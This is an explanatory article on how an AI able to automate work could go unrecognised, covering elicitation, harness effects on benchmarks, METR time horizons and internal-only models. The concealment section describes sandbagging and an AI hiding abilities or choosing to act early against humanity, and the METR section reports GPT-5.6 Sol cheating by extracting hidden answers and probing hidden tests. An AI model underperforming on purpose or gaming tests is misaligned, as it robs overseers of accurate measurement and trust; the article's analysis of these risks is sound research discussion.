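# Delayed recognition of superintelligence: how an AI able to automate work could go unrecognised for years

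## The scenario and the dates it separates

Delayed recognition of superintelligence is a scenario from the debate over how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will match and then exceed human ability. In it, an AI system takes on harder and harder work over several years. Each step looks like a modest improvement, and few people remark on it. Years later, most people agree that the system, or an early version of it, could have automated most of that work from the start.

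People talking about AI often confuse the year a machine becomes able to do something with the year people accept that it can. This is easiest to do when progress is gradual. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that human-level AI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, there was no particular day on which anybody had to notice that it had arrived.

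### What "could automate work" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most economically valuable cognitive work at human level or better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, uses nearly the same definition, taken from a list of eight. The definitions on that list set very different standards. One requires a system to carry out most professions as well as a typical human, while another requires it to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The same system can therefore count as AGI under one definition and not under another, even when everyone agrees on what it can do.

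A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Automating most work is much less demanding, since it requires only matching ordinary employees at most work. A system that keeps accounts as well as an average bookkeeper can replace the bookkeeper even if it adds nothing to accounting theory.

The system could automate a job without being good at it. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, grades automation in Planned Obsolescence by imagining that all the humans leave a sector and asking how far output would fall. In every major sector so far, it would fall to nothing; without farmers, for example, combine harvesters would sit idle. Cotra calls the first point at which machines alone could produce anything "adequacy". At "parity", losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the humans. At "supremacy", output would rise if the humans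 left, as it already would in chess. "Could automate most work" sits somewhere along this range, depending on how much lost output one will tolerate. Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if removing the humans would slow it by less than 25 per cent, and concedes that the number is arbitrary.

A delay in recognising AGI also matters for superintelligence, because the time between the two may be short. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives even odds that it would take less than four years to get from there to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields. If his guess is about right, superhuman systems could arrive during a five-year delay in recognising AGI.

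### Dates and lags

The *capability date* is when a system that could do the work first exists, whether or not anyone knows it. The *demonstration date* is when someone first shows the ability, in a test or in real work. The *deployment date* is when the ability enters widely used products or workflows. The *recognition date* is when a stated group (the developer, experts, the public) accepts that the system has the ability.

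The *recognition lag* is the time from the capability date to the recognition date. The *diffusion gap* is the time from when AI could do most knowledge work to when it does a large share of it. Alexander sets that share at half of knowledge-work jobs and gives even odds that the gap will last less than ten years. The lag is a delay in belief rather than use, so it can be long while the gap is short, or the reverse.

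Sarma and colleagues divide the same period into three stages. Capability existence begins when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that developed it. Operational deployment follows when the ability becomes part of widely used products or workflows, before any broad effect on society. The onset of societal transformation comes when AI begins to have significant, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. Computer scientists typically forecast the first stage and economists the last. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be correct.

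RAND's stages do not include recognition, which could come at once if the developer tests well and publishes its results, or only when the economic statistics change. Sarma and colleagues give a reason to expect recognition to come later than capability. Benchmarks can show that a system performs well on narrow tasks, but the broad, real-world abilities of greatest concern may be difficult to verify in a laboratory. They also discuss a proxy that some frameworks use, a threshold for the computing power used in training. Computing power is comparatively easy to observe, but it is a crude measure because the same amount can yield different levels of ability and developers often keep the figures to themselves.

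The capability date is itself imprecise. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers notice a faint haze that gradually thickens, and no single step takes them inside, though later it is clear that they were in the cloud for a time. Superintelligence is the clear air above. Ord argues that a person's own definition of AGI is vague enough that they might have trouble naming the year it was met, even in hindsight. The capability date is therefore a range of years, and a recognition lag shorter than that range means very little. If an ability takes two years to arrive and experts accept it a year after that, they have not been slow to recognise it. The scenario requires a lag much longer than the range.

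A false alarm gives a negative lag. If engineers accept a system as AGI two years before any system can automate work, their lag is minus two years.

### An invented timeline

Suppose that a company finishes training a model in 2028. With the right harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act), this model could do most knowledge work about as well as the people who do it now, but nobody has built that harness. From 2029 the company sells the model as an office assistant. Customers use it for letters, then spreadsheets, then larger pieces of projects, though people still divide up the work and check it. In 2031 a university group builds the harness and tests the 2028 model on several hundred tasks from ordinary jobs, and the model completes most of them. The company accepts the result that year, but everyone else takes longer to accept it.

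| Event | Year | Years after the capability date |
|---|---|---|
| Capability date | 2028 | 0 |
| Deployment date | 2029 | 1 |
| Demonstration date | 2031 | 3 |
| Recognition by the developer | 2031 | 3 |
| Recognition by most experts | 2033 | 5 |
| Onset of societal transformation | 2035 | 7 |
| Recognition by most of the public | 2036 | 8 |
| AI does half of knowledge work | 2038 | 10 |

The recognition lag is three years for the developer, five for the experts and eight for the public, and the diffusion gap is ten. The researcher who forecast 2028 and the economist who forecast 2035 were both right. A panel of experts polled in 2032 would have said that AGI did not exist. With Alexander's four-year step, the first superhuman system also appears in 2032, before most experts have accepted that the human-level one exists. A forecasting question about AGI could resolve to the date in almost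 any row, depending on its written rules.

In the scenario, someone goes back to the old model, which is unlikely in practice. Sarma and colleagues count four laboratories that released major new models within 25 days at the end of 2025, each briefly taking first place in the rankings. When new models appear this quickly, researchers will usually test the newest one. If it succeeds, they learn only the latest possible year for the capability date, and the first able model may be out of service before anyone thinks to test it.

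### Four cases

An AI may be able to do work that no one has tried giving it. Cotra argues that people will not easily tell when AI first becomes adequate at AI research, because no one would bother to hand research over to machines that could only just manage it. She thinks present agents are not there yet. Left alone, they would probably get stuck, and progress would stop within weeks. But adequacy is a very low bar. She thinks tens of thousands of agents writing bad code for years might push the field forward a little, and she would not be totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached the milestone. Poor performance becomes a weaker reason not to try as the machines improve. Once they are near parity with human researchers, a company that never tried them would be passing up a great deal of money.

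Other systems are used but not acknowledged, and the people who benefit from their work regard them as tools. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that earlier in 2026 Brockman said new models had gone from doing about 20 per cent of a person's tasks to about 80 per cent, but put progress towards AGI at only "70 to 80%". These are a vendor's figures and rest on no published measurement, but they show how someone can report very heavy use and still not call the technology AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's observation that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" whenever machines cross them, and demote the task in question to a mechanical one. If people keep doing this, they might never recognise a superintelligence.

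A system that is acknowledged but little used is easy to confuse with this scenario, but it has a diffusion gap and no recognition lag. On the day Brockman spoke of an AGI era, OpenAI was limiting Astra to a small set of enterprise customers, Fortune reported. In remarks that Lockwood has collected on his website, Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, has suggested that AI able to do most or all jobs will exist in much less than five years and may then need one to five years to reach white-collar roles. An office that doesn't use AI is therefore poor evidence of delayed recognition, because its managers may know what the systems can do and be waiting for a regulator.

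A system could also be known only to its developer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *TIME* in August 2026 that the company was "not quite yet" at AGI but would have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of the year, as quoted by Lockwood. If that happens, the developer's lag would be close to zero, while everyone else's would have begun. Sarma and colleagues note that legal, regulatory or strategic constraints may keep such a system from wide release for some time. Even an announcement might not end the lag. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* discusses the case in which outsiders cannot check the claim and most reject it.

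### Recognition by whom

Astra shows how much recognition depends on who is judging. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI and leaves users to decide whether this model qualifies. The company has not taken the same position. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger, as it had been under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (*New Stack*, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The agreement had given somebody a financial reason to fix a date for AGI, and that particular reason no longer exists.

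Thirteen months after publishing criteria for a first stage of AGI, the consultancy Forrester declared them met, if only just, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Information Age reported that other experts questioned Brockman's claim. The model therefore had a recognition date that month for one executive and one consultancy, but not for its critics.

Before Astra existed, some people had already accepted that AGI had arrived. Vahid Kazemi, a technical employee of OpenAI, said so in December 2024 because the company's models were "better than most humans at most tasks" (quoted in Windows Central). Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived, but he meant an agent that builds a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. A recognition lag can be measured only for one group, one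 system and one definition, so the 21 months between Kazemi's claim and Brockman's are not a lag. The two men were talking about different models and had not agreed on a definition.

Superintelligence needs its own dates. In an essay for ChatGPT's fourth birthday, at the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders still treated it as something yet to be built, writing that the company would rather never build it than give up human control, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Yet that same month Altman told an audience in Abu Dhabi that AI was now, in most cases, smarter than the best scientists, and that it had not been in January. *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, notes that he offered no specific evidence and points instead to the hundreds of mathematical papers that OpenAI had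 published from its models. The proofs look technically correct but are so hard to follow that researchers may need years to check them in detail, according to an estimate the article takes from *Futurism*. If the proofs hold, the models already had the ability when the papers were published, and mathematicians will have taken years to accept it. Until the checking is finished, outsiders cannot tell whether recognition is lagging behind a real ability or Altman's claim is unfounded.

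### Missed ability and hidden ability

People may miss an ability through inattention. Nobody may have tried the system on the work, the test may be too narrow, or the system may fail because the procedure is unfamiliar to it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns about this last kind of false negative. Nothing is hiding the ability in these cases, so a better harness or a longer trial ought to shorten the lag. For the lag to last many years, many people with money at stake would have to keep overlooking the same thing.

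Concealment is harder to deal with. A developer may keep quiet for commercial or strategic reasons, or the system may deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Alexander describes an AI that pretends to work on making AI safe but deliberately fails because success would not serve its goals. He thinks a superintelligence inside a laboratory could plausibly be smart enough to lie in wait. A low test score therefore can't show that a system lacks an ability, because a system that successfully hid the ability would also score low. Investigators would need other evidence, such as staff testimony, records of what the developer uses the system for, or methods that examine a model's internals without relying on its answers.

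Astral Codex Ten also gives a reason to doubt that an AI would hide its abilities for very long. Most AIs should expect their makers to replace them before they become strong enough to win a conflict with humanity, so even a rational AI with hostile aims has reason to risk acting early. The argument does not apply to secrecy by a developer, and it is weaker for an AI that expects its successors to share its goals.

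## Ability that tests do not show

A test score is a lower bound on what an AI model can do. If a model reliably solves problems it has never seen, it has the ability to solve them. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the tester may also have worded the question badly, allowed too little computing time or left out a tool the model needed. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. When testers do this badly, they underestimate the model, even if nobody is hiding anything.

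The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote on Twitter in July 2020 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having a language model generate text, and he had been trying out GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had announced that May. *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a MetaFilter discussion thread, quotes him. Branwen added that in the great majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. He compares the model to a child taking an IQ test, who can easily get a low score out of fear of the psychologist but will hardly ever get a very high one by accident.

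Some of GPT-3's reported failures were the testers' fault. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two academic critics of language models, used the text-adventure game AI Dungeon to look for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. The game ran a version of GPT-3 that the game's makers had retrained on adventure stories. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them. Gwern also mentions a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did worse than chance on this test in OpenAI's own paper, but better prompts raised its score above 70 per cent.

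Gwern's standard is whether any prompt works. That is too generous if the tester may choose a new prompt for each question. Davis tested a prompt of the kind people had written to stop GPT-3 from giving serious answers to nonsense questions. The prompt told the model to reply "Yo be real" to nonsense, and Davis added three examples and the option of saying "I don't know". GPT-3 then sometimes answered "Yo be real" to meaningful questions and "I don't know" to many easy ones. A tester who knows the right answer and keeps changing the prompt until the model gives it is supplying part of the ability. To automate a job, a model needs to work with one way of prompting across the whole job, before anybody knows the answers.

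### Asking for the steps

A better prompt can also help with many questions at once. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to every question they gave a model. After the model wrote out some reasoning, they gave it the question and the reasoning again with a second prompt, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number in the reply as its answer. Most of their experiments used text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family. The scores below are for that model, with and without the added sentence.

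| Test | Plain question | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Tracking a coin through four possible flips | 12.8% | 91.4% |
| SingleEq (easier arithmetic) | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 64.6% |

Gwern argues that this should work because a model like GPT-3 does a limited amount of computation before each piece of text it produces, and a problem with many steps may need more. Writing the steps down spreads the computation over more text. That would also explain why the sentence helped so little with easy sums and slightly lowered the score on common sense.

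Part of the improvement came from the wording used to ask for the final answer. When Kojima and colleagues changed only that wording, the coin-flip score without the extra sentence rose from 12.8 to 53.8 per cent. The gains on MultiArith and GSM8K remained large after the same change. Gains from different methods could also be combined. With the extra sentence and no retraining, the GSM8K score of PaLM, a much larger model from Google, rose from 12.5 to 43.0 per cent. It reached 70.1 per cent when they also had the same model solve each problem several times and took the most common answer.

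This ability went unmeasured in text-davinci-002 for at most about eleven months, because the model's training data ran to June 2021 and Kojima and colleagues tested it in April and May 2022. The delay was two years if counted from the announcement of the first GPT-3, but some hobbyists had known a version of the trick since 2020, well before researchers measured the ability. Gwern describes users who found that GPT-3 could not solve a simple maths problem in a single step but could when they recast it as a conversation with an anime character called Holo.

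Testers still find large gains from changing a prompt. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) measures how often models ask a clarifying question when a request is vague, as a sensible employee would. Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, asked 1.6 per cent of the time, and 38.4 per cent of the time after a single prompt encouraged it to. The prompt made the model ask more often but did not teach it to ask better questions.

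For agents, the harness matters more than the wording of the prompt. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 per cent of the problems in the programming test SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2 per cent with a lot. But the same paper mentions an experiment with 62,808 trials on safety tests, in which the harness made little difference once the format of the questions was held constant.

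### One model, two scores

In September 2026, the choice of harness changed the score of a leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by 37 points on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation ARC Prize, which runs the test, published results for two harnesses on the day the model launched. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans.

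The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model using it carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features of OpenAI's software. One preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and the other, called compaction, condenses a long session so the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of the run at each level of reasoning effort on unpublished games.

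| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

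The two best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort levels, but the gap at the "max" level is nearly as wide. With reasoning effort switched off, Astra scored far higher in the adapter than it did at any effort level in the Standard harness. The adapter was also cheaper at every level.

OpenAI had already seen this effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff read through the attempts and found that the test harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. Changing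 these two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, against an estimated 48 per cent for the average human tester. METR (2026), which measures what AI models can do, had published an evaluation of Sol on 26 June, and OpenAI's explanation came on 29 July. For at least a month, therefore, the published score was about a third of what Sol could reach with settings that OpenAI already used in its own products.

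OpenAI and ARC Prize each have a reasonable case for their harness. OpenAI trains and sells its models to keep their reasoning, so a test that deletes it measures performance under conditions customers rarely encounter. ARC Prize wants one simple interface for comparing every company's models, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with nothing more. An accountant who forgot everything between entries could still do the accounts from her own notes if they were good enough. Astra has to work this way under the Standard harness, and it earns a little under two-thirds of the score.

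The adapter gives Astra access to its own earlier thinking but no information about the games, so it seems fair to credit the model with most of the 99.9 per cent. It is harder to give the model most of the credit for its results with a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run programs. For one maze game, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such help.

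Score comparisons can mislead when they don't mention the harness. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9 per cent. Many reports then compared that figure with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from a different harness, Standard. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the site had made this mistake itself. It gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol, which is still a very large rise from one model to the next.

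### Three meanings of "could"

A claim that an AI "could" automate work has to specify whether it means with any possible harness, with one that somebody could build at reasonable cost, or with one that somebody has already built. In the invented timeline, a model was finished in 2028, a university group built the harness for it in 2031, and most experts accepted the result in 2033. That model could automate work in 2028 under the first meaning, but not until 2031 under the third.

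| Meaning of "could" | Capability date | Experts' recognition lag |
|---|---|---|
| With any possible harness | 2020 or earlier | 13 years or more |
| With a harness buildable at reasonable cost | 2028 | 5 years |
| With a harness already built | 2031 | 2 years |

If any possible harness counts, nearly every model can do nearly everything. Gwern remarks that GPT-3 with an external memory is surely Turing-complete, meaning that it could in principle carry out any computation a computer can. An engineer could therefore write a program for doing office work and have GPT-3 execute it one step at a time. GPT-3 would then "do" the work, but all the skill would be in the program, which nobody knew how to write in 2020. A harness could also pass every question to a better model. If ability is defined this broadly, the scenario of delayed recognition is true of any future AGI and is therefore uninformative.

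Requiring a harness that already exists has the opposite fault. It dates a capability from when engineers build the harness, so an ability nobody has tried to use doesn't count. By this standard, text-davinci-002 could not do school maths until somebody typed the extra sentence. The definition therefore excludes almost all the lag caused by poor elicitation.

A harness that could be built at reasonable cost fits the scenario best, but it has to work on tasks its builders have not seen, since otherwise they could put the answers in. "Reasonable" also has to be defined as a sum of money. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its main study and less on the others. That is a sensible budget for a test, but it is tiny compared with the payroll of the people whose work a general office system would take over. An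 employer with that payroll could reasonably spend a thousand times as much. Running costs matter too, since an employer will not replace an employee with a system that costs more.

Whether an AI already had an ability depends on the case and on which of these meanings is used. The adapter for Astra uses documented features that any developer can call, as TNW points out, so Astra could play the games on the day of its release even by the strictest standard. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but later cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. Opus 5 could already have done this before Nvidia built the harness, unless the harness was very expensive or contained a lot of information about the games.

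This standard is difficult to apply at the time, because nobody in 2028 can know what a good team would have achieved with a year's work that nobody commissioned. Looking back from 2031 doesn't fully settle the matter either. If the university group relied on an idea from 2030, no reasonable sum would have bought the harness in 2028, and the capability date moves to 2030. The 2028 date in the table assumes that the know-how already existed and people failed to use it. That was true of the step-by-step prompt and the settings in ARC-AGI-3, which cost almost nothing, but it may not be true of a harness for most knowledge work.

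### Papers about old models

Most people never test a model themselves but read what somebody else found, often with a model that is no longer among the best. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in published studies lag behind the best available. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for terms such as "large language model" or "ChatGPT" and collected 112,303 papers, nearly all from January 2022 to April 2026. They kept the 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task, in medicine, law or coding for example, and reported a numerical result.

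Researchers used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how far the AI models tested in papers lagged behind the best public models. The research group Epoch AI builds this index by combining results from many benchmarks into a single scale, with GPT-5 set at 150. For each paper, the researchers subtracted the score of the best model tested from that of the best public model at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers they could score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart, and Anthropic released them about nine months apart. At that pace, the median paper tested a model about a year behind the best one available. The gap has been growing by about four points a year.

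The size of this gap depends heavily on a guess about when researchers ran their tests. Only 18.4 per cent of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could process state the test date, and for the rest the pair assume that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap is 3.52 points, or about four months, though these may be more careful papers than most. If the pair assume no delay before publication, the median rises to 14.84 points, or about 17 months at the same pace. This is roughly the gap when readers first see the result.

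The analysis has other weaknesses. Where a paper says only "ChatGPT", the main analysis assumes a GPT-3.5 model from June 2023, though interpreting the name according to the date lowers the median only to 9.01. A language model extracted the data. The pair estimate that they found about 60 per cent of the relevant papers in the part of the literature they checked. They did not rerun any of the tests, and they point out that a paper reporting a failure may still be right about the newest models.

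The researchers found no tendency for papers with negative conclusions to use older models, though they had expected one. The gap for negative papers was 0.29 points smaller than for positive ones, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Sceptics do not seem especially likely to test outdated models.

The larger problem may be how the papers state their results. About half of the abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general instead of the model tested, and this has become more common each year. Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2 per cent say in the full text whether it was on. Of those that tested a model that can use tools, only 5.6 per cent say whether it was given any. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may be unable to find out that the researchers tested a small old model with its reasoning switched off.

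To illustrate how such choices could add up, Gringras and Salahshoor start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, apply nine downgrades, including an older model and no tools, and end at 9.9 per cent. The estimate is rough because only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements, and each of those three also involves a change of model. But even a tenfold understatement in print doesn't last long if developers and their customers can see the higher score. An expert who relies on journals could recognise an ability a year or two late, but would have to ignore all other evidence to be five years late.

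### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A model can also outgrow a test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure that runs into this problem most visibly. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of them and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. With length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has this form:

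p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled human needs, p is the model's chance of success, and b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes four-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time.

To estimate h, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than h, including some long enough that the model usually fails. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, many large values of h fit the results almost equally well. METR reached that point with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version in March 2026 and put its horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95 per cent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure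 horizons above 16 hours. Its earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model, was 2 hours 42 minutes, and the upper end of the range was 5 hours 50 minutes.

Longer tasks would help, but somebody has to design them and pay experts to spend days on each one. METR also has few staff, and each evaluation takes them at least a week or two. When they updated their tracker in May 2026, it had no measurement for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7.

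GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR could count such attempts as failures, leave them out or count them as successes.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
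|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the last figure at nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success overstates that ability if the model cheated because it was stuck. METR judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on other evidence that included scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

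Time horizons can also be used to estimate how much delay poor testing can cause. Suppose the true horizon is always g times the measured one and horizons double every T months. Then models reach any given horizon T × log₂(g) months before the tests show it. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and Mythos's at 16 hours or more in March 2026. That is almost three doublings in seven months, or one about every two and a half months. This figure is rough, because the ends of the interval for Mythos give doubling times from one and a half to four months, and METR enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements.

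Even at the slower pace of one doubling every four months, tests would have to understate the horizon by a factor of about 33,000 to delay recognition by five years. The highest and lowest values for Sol differ by a factor of 24, or about 18 months of progress at that pace. If progress slowed to one doubling a year, a factor of 32 would be enough for a five-year delay. Poor tests can therefore hide an ability for many years only if AI improves slowly. When it improves fast, a new model soon does with a crude harness what the old one could have done with a good one.

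### Scores that are too high

All of this assumes the measured successes are genuine, but a model may have seen the questions during training, which researchers call contamination. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that academics had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models in about a year. If developers train on these conversations, later models may repeat answers they could not have worked out. ARC Prize keeps some of its games unpublished partly for this reason.

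A developer can also inflate a score without seeing the questions. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell. METR had published each task's topic. A laboratory that trained its model on those topics would raise the model's horizon, perhaps without meaning to. One commenter replied that the case for rapid progress also rests on six years of earlier measurements and on similar trends in other data. This evidence is better support for the overall trend than for any particular model's horizon.

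Developers also choose which results to publish. TNW reports, based on Fortune's comparison of archived copies, that OpenAI changed five figures on Astra's launch page after publication. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave Fortune a more innocent explanation, that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch. Good elicitation also involves trying several harnesses, so the same practice can correct an underestimate of a model's ability or produce an overestimate. Testing the model on new tasks would help show which has happened.

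Astra's results were less striking on tests closer to paid work than on the puzzle games. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 80 points higher than its predecessor on long pieces of knowledge work, using a rating like the one for chess players. It scored lower by about the same amount on another set of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and was also worse at banking support. A model can therefore get a nearly perfect score on a hard reasoning test while doing worse than its predecessor on ordinary office tasks.

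METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks come mostly from software and related fields, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Each task is self-contained, so AI should be compared with a new hire or freelancer rather than an employee who already knows the project. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

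The 50 per cent success rate used to define a time horizon can also mislead. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning the model would not finish a job made up of such tasks, because about a third of the work would never get done.

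## Systems known only inside the laboratory

Better tests help only people who have access to the model. Until release, that means the developer and anyone it allows to test the model. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had three internal models in early November 2026 that were better than any the public had seen, so anyone judging AI by the best model on sale was judging one that ranked fourth at best.

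### From training to release

Training a model produces a series of saved versions, which staff can try before training ends. When a version looks useful, the company begins internal deployment, in which its own engineers and researchers work with the model but the public cannot. Outside testers may get access next, under an agreement about what they can publish. Release comes last, often to a few customers before everyone else. These steps overlap, and some models are never released.

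A few outsiders learn of an ability before the public does. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, from Backlist, describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' private reasoning. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but could not edit METR's conclusions.

Developers have several reasons to wait. One is safety. Anthropic is holding some newer models back from general release until it can detect misuse better, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Another is competition. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing what drives the company's progress "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

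Cost can also keep a model inside the company. A model that needs a great deal of computing power for each answer may be worth running on the company's own research but too expensive to sell to millions of people. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, expects companies to release few models while AI is rapidly improving AI, because they would rather use their resources to go faster. The same model can also do more inside the company than outside it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks companies run their AIs with something like 10,000 times the computing power that ordinary users get. The figure is offhand, but if it is even roughly right, customers can have access to a model for months without seeing its best work.

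### The public's view in AI 2027

The best-known account of a gap between a company's internal and public AI systems is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. At the end of 2025, OpenBrain's latest public model is Agent-0, and the company is preparing a much larger successor, Agent-1, in its new data centres. From early 2027, OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself and uses them for AI research, so it develops the next system sooner.

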